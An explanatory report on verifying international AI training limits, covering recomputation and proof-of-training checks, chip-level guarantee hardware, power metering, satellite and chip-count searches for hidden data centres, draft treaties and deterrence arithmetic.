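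Karvonen and colleagues propose a check that tolerates such differences. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total is chosen. If the operator and the verifier generate their random numbers from the same starting value, only rounding differences remain. The verifier runs the whole recorded answer through the tested model at once, which is three to five times faster than generating it, and measures how far each recorded token's total is below the highest total. The gap is zero if the verifier's calculation picks the same token, and small if two tokens nearly tied. If the operator used a different model, the gaps are larger on average.

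In the tests, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. If 2 percent of tokens mismatched independently, only about one honest 300-token answer in 400 would match in full. The method therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range that honest machines produce. With 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits. For one model, a small change in the sampling settings was harder to detect when honest operators used different types of chip, because their results varied more.

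The tolerance has to be wide enough for honest operators to pass many checks in a row. If one honest record in 1,000 fails, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false accusation.

To protect weights and customer data, the operator can send the originals only to a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster reruns the sample and releases only the verdict. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else, would make that cluster unnecessary, but such proofs are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

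### Following the declared code and data

Much of the later work on verifying training builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The weights at any moment of a training run depend on their starting values, the settings and all the data so far, so they can be used to identify the run. In Shavit's scheme, firmware interrupts each chip at random moments, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints (full copies of the weights). Inspectors later collect a hash from a chip and ask the developer for the transcript of the run that produced it.

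To test the transcript, the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first on the declared data and checks whether the result comes close to the second. Rerunning a few segments takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. The rerun could happen on the same kind of trusted cluster, so that the verifier never sees the data or the weights.

Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors need to examine. Suppose a run exceeds the limit by about 10^25 FLOP, which would take 314 H100s running at full speed for a year, and the owner hides them among 100,000 chips. Each chip stores a snapshot every ten days on average. Inspectors who examine about 63 random chips a month then have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that took part in the run. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover the whole world, compared with 280 at the International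 Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. That estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and the work grows with the number of chips and their speed.

Inspectors need to physically examine the hardware because a state could tamper with the firmware that keeps the log, and most such tampering leaves damage they can find.

Forged transcripts are a harder problem. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the test, and a state might spend more on a convincing forgery than the original run cost. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights a random snapshot will capture. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. These measures would make forgery riskier, but Shavit left finding a provably secure test to later research. Some chips would also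 have to be exempt from the logging, because the firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling.

### A second processor beside each chip

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose hardware that could support all three claims. They would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all data and instructions passing between them. It could count operations, check which model the chip has loaded and keep hashes of the training data. Guarantee processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into one signed statement, for example that a model was trained with less than an agreed number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number.

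If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently. The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on them, and either the chip's owner, a government or a group of governments could have the power to change those rules. To keep the rules current, the chip might stop working unless its owner installed regular updates, for example every three months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both changes to the chip itself and parts added to existing hardware, including a repurposed network controller.

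A cheaper option would be to use the H100's existing performance counters, which track operations and memory traffic. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a hostile operator, because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival governments can examine it. Each government would still have to check that the factory had built the published design. Cankaya and colleagues avoid jointly trusted processors because, according to a 2026 survey they cite, no single technique can give enough assurance of this against a highly capable adversary. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's data through a second processor would slow it down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes the modules as conceptual. Petrie and colleagues are confident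 that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

### Six overlapping layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six layers, since each of these mechanisms has a serious weakness. The first layer uses security features inside the chips. Two more use external devices, which are network taps and physical sensors such as power meters. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Once fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself.

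The layers would mostly fail for different reasons. A flaw in Nvidia's firmware could corrupt the logs of every chip, but it would not affect a power meter or stop an engineer from reporting a violation. If three independent layers each miss a violation 30 percent of the time, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher if layers share a weak point. For instance, network taps and power meters may both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data.

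*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that a power meter by itself limits hidden computation only loosely, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can run the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work, without raising the total above what an honest run might use. In the worst case on Nvidia's A100, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

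The limit fell to 0.059 when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under known operating conditions and impose the strictest further restrictions. The remainder still matters in a large data centre. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden capacity would equal 5,900 chips at full speed, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days.

A simpler use of meters is to build confidence that a data centre contains no undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing the centre's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips.

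The layers that depend on people need little new technology, so governments could introduce them first. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, which is hard to estimate for a military programme in a closed state. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can do harm by exposing secrets or concentrating power. They would require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware.

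### When running a model is part of training it

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, which Amodo's first claim assumes are separate. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference and can take up most of the computation. The run's power readings might therefore look much like those of the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, which was mostly inference with occasional small updates. Neither they nor Kimpson recorded reinforcement learning, so its detection rate is unknown.

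The developer can also divide the work between sites. One data centre runs the model to produce the attempts, without changing its weights, and another uses them to update the model. The first site could truthfully prove that it only runs models, even though it does much of the work of training. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, creates the same problem. Proof that a site does only inference is therefore of little use unless the verifier also knows where the outputs go.

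Reinforcement learning is also a problem for Shavit's scheme, because the model produces the training data as it trains, so the developer cannot commit to them in advance. Shavit saw no obvious solution. Perhaps the developer could commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the starting values for the random numbers, and the verifier could then recheck a sample of the model's attempts with the method of Karvonen and colleagues. That would be a natural extension of their method, which they tested only on ordinary inference.

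AI systems that carry out research also mix inference with training runs. Recomputation could show which model produced each piece of work, which is the use Amodo means when it gives internal research as an example of its second claim. A rule against unsupervised AI research would need proof that humans reviewed the work, which recomputation could not provide.

These problems seriously weaken any rule that permits inference and restricts training, and the power signatures and traffic limits that would enforce it. Recomputation and metering are less affected because they can cover any declared work, whatever its purpose. A treaty could therefore count all large-scale computation and require developers to declare what each part is for. That would also bring ordinary commercial services under inspection and create far more records to store and check.

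### How much of this exists

In April 2026 Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. The table gives the ratings for those that bear on what chips compute.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Power measurement | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Attestation secure enough for a treaty | Needs research |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research |
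| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Needs research |
| Hardware off-switches | Needs research |
| Traffic limits built into chips | Speculative |

The mechanisms classed as "need research" are technically plausible but have no working prototype. A treaty would depend most on metering, proof of training and off-switches, so Ansari sees a mismatch between what governments would need and what engineers can supply.

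Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Studies by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson have since begun to supply such figures, but both used an H200 chip that Amodo hosts, and nobody has yet shown that the results hold for a real cluster with thousands of chips.

Amodo is also building a pilot system for recomputation, using network taps and the checking method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of H200s. According to Amodo's post, a start-up called Lucid Computing is running a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team that tries to defeat the mechanisms has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. The post gives the firms' own descriptions of both projects and no results from either. Lucid's testbed should be the more informative of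 the two because its red team is separate from the developers, whereas in the power studies the researchers who built the detectors also chose the disguises.

Baker and colleagues expect that operators will probably be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. In the meantime, authorities could still cut a facility's power as a last resort.

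## Could a secret data centre be found?

Inspectors can only check what chips compute in data centres they know about. Their chances of finding an undeclared one depend mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (AI chips with the combined processing power of 10,000 H100s), which draws roughly 10 megawatts, is mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide it. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out that an owner who tried could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

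### What a data centre looks like from above

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits on the data centre's roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers recognise AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and electrical substation, which together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. The researchers usually start from a hint about where to look. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

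The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing a site can hold. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From this it calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. It expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Outsiders can measure sites in China in the same way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips and supplies its chips with 170 megawatts. Epoch AI could tell that one building was running because some of its moving fans had left coloured smears in an image from August 2026. The estimate also drew on company disclosures, which would not exist for a secret site.

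Infrared images can also help identify a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. The same report says visual satellite images probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, so any site found by satellite would still need a closer look.

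Smaller sites have less distinctive cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, although the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

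The most direct evidence for the 10-megawatt figure comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure rests on this one analysis. It shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but researchers who made more effort, or intelligence agencies with better tools, might find smaller sites.

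The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, though that rate would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million ordinary buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to follow up.

Epoch AI's experience suggests that a search that starts without a hint may not reliably find data centres as small as 10 megawatts. It says its database could be missing many below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

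### Electricity records, paperwork and people

A data centre draws power at a steady rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company could search its records for this pattern, but it would find many customers that are not AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts, and smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. Millions of American customers have loads comparable to 100 kilowatts, which is what about 100 H100s draw.

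A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to see these records. They are most useful when combined with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity.

Sensors on the ground can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions, and may reveal underground activity invisible to satellites. Because the sensors have to be near the site, Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to check a suspected site rather than to search for one. Intelligence agencies can also monitor network traffic, but a training run's heaviest traffic stays inside the data centre.

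Building a data centre produces paperwork that could help reveal it. In the United States, developers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and Epoch AI uses these permits to learn how many generators a site has and how powerful they are. But some countries publish far more permits than others. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies supplying other specialised data-centre components could also disclose their records, and Wasil and colleagues propose using customs data to track key components across borders.

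Builders, technicians and researchers know things that images do not show, such as who uses a site and what for. Wasil and colleagues recommend that countries cooperate to protect whistleblowers across borders. Small sites are also harder to detect this way, because they employ fewer people who could report them.

Once evidence points to a particular building, someone has to inspect it. Nuclear verification combines such evidence with inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare their nuclear material, inspectors check the declared amounts, and further measures address undeclared facilities. According to Wasil and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan inspections. Baker and colleagues would also borrow the agency's practice of verifying a facility's design, to check that a declared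 data centre has no hidden room of undeclared chips.

### What a hidden site could compute

The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need for each of two training runs, assuming each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second at 40 percent utilisation. The last column gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment for a site that nobody has tried to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Detection from outside |
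|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | Mostly detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | No distinctive exterior |

These times may be too long. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which almost double an H100's top speed. At the same utilisation, the times in the table would all roughly halve.

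A site with 1,000 H100s could therefore exceed the lowest limit in the draft agreements, 10^24 FLOP, within a month, and satellites might well miss the site. A site with 10,000 would need only three days, so inspectors who noticed it after training began would probably be too late.

Searchers have much more time to find a large site while it is under construction. Construction takes at least months, though even the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Free, frequent satellite images show both the clearing of the land and the new buildings. Watching for construction helps only with sites built after the search begins. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but how difficult depends on intelligence agencies' capabilities, which are mostly secret.

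### Subtracting the chips that inspectors can account for

Another approach is to count all the AI chips ever made and subtract those whose whereabouts are known. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but it had found the facilities that housed only 15 percent of the total. The 20.2 million figure is probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI elsewhere puts Google's five million H100-equivalents at about 25 percent of the world total.

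That leaves 4.5 million. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, though the bound is very loose. A million H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in seven hours and 10^27, the highest ceiling in the drafts, in 29 days.

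Epoch AI has since located many more chips. In September 2026, its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. On 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States. A government with inspectors and access to company records could presumably find more.

Ownership records do not establish where a chip is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and its figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Sales records presumably list many of these chips under the first buyer's name.

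According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. No court has established what happened to the other roughly 50,000. Sales records alone would not have shown that they were missing.

The upper bound is reliable only if inspectors also count the 15.7 million chips of known owners, since a government that broke an agreement could use some of them. An error of 5 percent in the total of 20.2 million would also undermine it, because that is a million chips, as many as the bound itself. The count is based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) notes. Governments may have better figures, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China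 Have?* expresses the hope that Washington secretly keeps a credible estimate for China.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes requiring the leading chip producers to hand over detailed production and sales records. Auditors would compare these with the compute each country declares, then use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. Choussat and Khoja believe this would let the United States and China measure confidently how many chips exist. They may be right about the number, but Epoch AI's smuggling estimate suggests that the records could still fail to show where several hundred thousand already-sold chips are.

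### Following chips from the factory

New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Under the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would register each AI chip when the factory makes it and follow it through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the regime, and they would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

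A lower compute threshold weakens chip tracking less than it weakens satellite search, because inspectors follow each chip separately. Tracking still becomes somewhat weaker, because a thief could exceed the threshold by stealing fewer chips in transit. Secret chip factories are a smaller concern for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. Simpler factories might become feasible later, but they would still be easier to detect than the data centres they supplied.

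Each month without tracking adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to search for. Epoch AI's world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder. Koopmanschap and Barten's July paper gives a figure of 20.2 million. Part of that increase may reflect better data rather than new chips.

Inspectors at TSMC and the three leading memory makers would miss China's own production. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips, and the industry analysts SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei shipped about 507,000 of them in 2024. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek reportedly wants the chips for inference, but chips that can run models can generally train them too.

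An agreement would therefore need inspectors at SMIC. They would have to account for rejected chips as well as working ones, because many of the Ascend chips made there are faulty. They would also need access to Chinese memory factories, whose output of high-bandwidth memory Epoch AI expects to grow through 2028. China would want the same assurance about chips made for American companies. If Beijing kept inspectors out of its factories, new chips could keep reaching hidden data centres, and the search for them would never end.

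Current Chinese chips use a lot of power for the computing they do, which helps a search. The Horinger site has about 2.1 kilowatts of power per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from the same chips would need about 21 megawatts, and more cooling equipment as a result.

### Why the search gets harder each year

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a compute ceiling has to fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not quantify this decline, but two assumed rates show how much it matters. If a dangerous capability requires 10^25 FLOP today, 10,000 H100s can supply that in 29 days.

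- If the requirement halves every year, it falls to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, and 1,250 H100s can supply that in the same 29 days.
- If it falls to a third every year, it drops to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and 370 H100s are enough.

In both cases, satellites would by then probably miss a project that they could probably have found at the start. Chips missed in the first search also become more useful. At the slower rate, 10,000 hidden H100s could do after three years what would have taken 80,000 at the start, even if inspectors had stopped the owner from adding any more.

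Newer chips also make a secret data centre harder to find, because they fit the same processing power into a smaller site. Training might even become practical on consumer graphics cards, which would be far harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these cards out of their analysis.

Developers can also spread one training run over distant sites, as start-ups have done with fairly small models. If 100 sites shared 10,000 H100s equally, each site would draw about 100 kilowatts and look like many other commercial buildings. Baker and colleagues expect distributed training to make hidden clusters harder to find. Whistleblower programmes and records that track each chip from one holder to the next could work even if every cluster were fairly small.

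Having more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they have an independent 2 percent chance of finding each of 100 sites, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. With a 0.1 percent chance per site, it is only about 10 percent. Finding one site would expose just 1 percent of the chips, though its staff and records might lead investigators to the others.

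### How good detection would have to be

No search can prove that inspectors have found every site above the threshold, as Koopmanschap and Barten's criterion for success requires. Wasil and colleagues set a more realistic standard, which is that a warning will probably come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. This standard allows for a hidden site that is too small to provide such an advantage before somebody finds it.

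Whether a search meets that standard depends on the compute ceiling it has to enforce. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a site of 1,000 H100s. The site needs about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it has a 90 percent chance of finishing undetected. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes nine and a half months, and the chance of remaining undetected that long is 37 percent. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take nearly eight years, and the chance of remaining undetected that long is practically zero.

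The same reasoning roughly shows which ceilings a search could enforce today. If inspectors can find every site of 10,000 H100s or more, a hidden site just below that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month but would need about 290 days to reach 10^26. A ceiling of 10^26 might then be enforceable. If determined owners can hide sites of up to 100,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out, the ceiling would have to be 10^27 for the same margin. Enforcing a ceiling of 10^24 would depend almost entirely on tracking chips and on people reporting violations.

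A higher ceiling is easier to check, but it also lets everyone train more capable models openly, and it would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems plausible for large sites if factory tracking starts early and includes China. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a search from outside would find sites of 1,000 H100s or fewer.

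## What would a treaty, its inspectors and its penalties look like?

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would limit the training of AI models. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. Their draft has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

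Three other proposals work through compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a "pause button" for large training runs. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, relies on national regulators to license AI development. Its details in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, would have each country that hosts large AI systems impose the limits.

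| Draft | Training limit | What goes on record | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, monitoring from 10^22 | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | American and Chinese inspectors | Loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or military action |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10^25 FLOP | Chip supply and buyers | Auditors and on-site inspectors | Seizure of chips, fines |
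| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP, licences from 10^25 | Chip locations and compute use | National regulators and on-site inspectors | Kill-switches |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP, reporting from 10^25 | Compute used to train and run models | National regulators, with cryptographic proof | Withheld licences, legal liability |

The 10^25 figure is less firm than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban, but *Toward a Global Regime* gives it as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

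Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what some leading developers were already using in 2025. They argue that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. A limit of 10^27 FLOP allows a thousand times as much compute, but they cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over six years a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what takes 10^27 today. Their draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

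*A Narrow Path* would also cap processing speed at 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s at full speed. A run at that speed would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, giving inspectors far longer to notice it.

Some draft treaties would let an international laboratory train models with more computing power than anyone else could use. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP with an exception for a "Multinational AGI Consortium" (AGI is AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks). Miotti's companion draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another plan, under which only a joint laboratory could train models above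 10^23 FLOP and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. A shared laboratory might make restraint more attractive, since members would have to build the most advanced models with their rivals but would not have to give them up altogether.

### From the register to the inspectors

Under the Scher draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The country would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

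Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that this cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned 10^24. Larger clusters can break the ban much sooner, and a search from outside the country may miss those with up to about a thousand chips. The register would therefore depend on each government searching its own territory, using compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Foreign inspectors would accompany the search, but Scher and colleagues concede that this may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines the search.

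Inspectors have much more power once the chips are in a declared facility. A developer planning to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an agreed list. If the available checks cannot show what a facility's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

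The draft treaty would let existing models stay in use. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft limits only their further training, to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accepted this because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research very much just by running. They add that once models can do so, a treaty will also have to control inference, which will require far more invasive checks.

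The research ban would be harder to verify than the rules on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on banned topics, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might expose a large secret programme but, according to the draft's commentary, a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

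An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does with the International Atomic Energy Agency even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

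### From a suspicion to a penalty

Suppose American intelligence suspects that China is running an undeclared data centre. The United States notifies China, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the United States can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Executive Council approves, China must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Each country would have to accept at most 20 such visits a year.

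A serious flaw in the procedure is that China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own site, because the Council decides by consensus and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of the convention's council vote to stop it.

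The veto also covers penalties. The Council can demand extra monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions only if both members agree. Protective Actions are the draft's term for sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing its chips or destroying them by military force. A country with credible evidence may take these actions by itself, though it should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. It has to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. That promise is unlikely to hold after an attack on a data centre in China or the United States. Because the Council's penalties can be vetoed, the draft has no dependable penalty between these two countries, which matter most, short of unilateral action.

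All these drafts also depend on governments controlling their own companies. *A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that assumption with cases from Chinese technology, finance and energy regulation. The objection is strong, because where one party controls the state, its leaders can overrule the regulator, and a certificate of compliance is then only as reliable as the leaders' own word. It is weaker against the Scher draft, in which American inspectors see the chips for themselves. But even under that draft, each country's own agency would punish researchers who break the research ban, and a foreign government could not force the agency to act.

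### What states could verify now

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers a wider range of agreements. To keep its conclusions robust, it makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread a training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly, so that less compute achieves more.
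- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to govern even that secret work in detail.

Some agreements pass this test with existing hardware. States can already verify that partners are using pooled resources as agreed, for instance in a joint research institution, because such institutions give their members a lot of information. States can also share chips or knowledge of AI risks if the sender is willing to tolerate some misuse.

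Rules on what data centres compute cannot yet be verified adequately. Harack and colleagues think they could be after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust to analyse the evidence. For the same period, they give only a "maybe" to a system for detecting AI emergencies from computing activity. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very difficult to verify, because weapons move around and no military wants a rival to examine them.

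Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. The positions are closer than they appear, and Aaron Scher contributed to both reports. His draft would place foreign inspectors beside the chips and require whatever they could not verify to be switched off. The Oxford report looks for checks that states could accept while still using AI for secret work. Governments could therefore set up crude data-centre verification quickly if they were frightened enough to put up with it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from past security agreements, likewise expects nations' tolerance for invasive monitoring to depend on how dangerous they think the technology is.

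### How much verification is enough

Verification does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses P if it is caught, and the chance of detection is p. Its expected return is

(1 − p) × G − p × P

The expected payoff from cheating is negative when the chance of detection, p, is greater than G / (G + P), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and P is the penalty if caught. With G = 10 and P = 30, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 25 percent. Tripling the penalty to 90 lowers that threshold to 10 percent.

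The penalty has to be believable, though. If the government thinks its rivals will impose the penalty of 30 only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 15 and the required chance of detection rises to 40 percent. A veto over penalties, like the one in the Scher draft, makes them less likely to be imposed, so inspectors need a better chance of detecting violations.

The formula also shows that negotiators can't judge how useful a quota of inspections is until they know how many suspicious sites it has to cover. If intelligence agencies have narrowed the search to 80 equally suspicious buildings, one of which hides the forbidden cluster, 20 visits have a 25 percent chance of finding it. With 800 such buildings, the chance is 2.5 percent.

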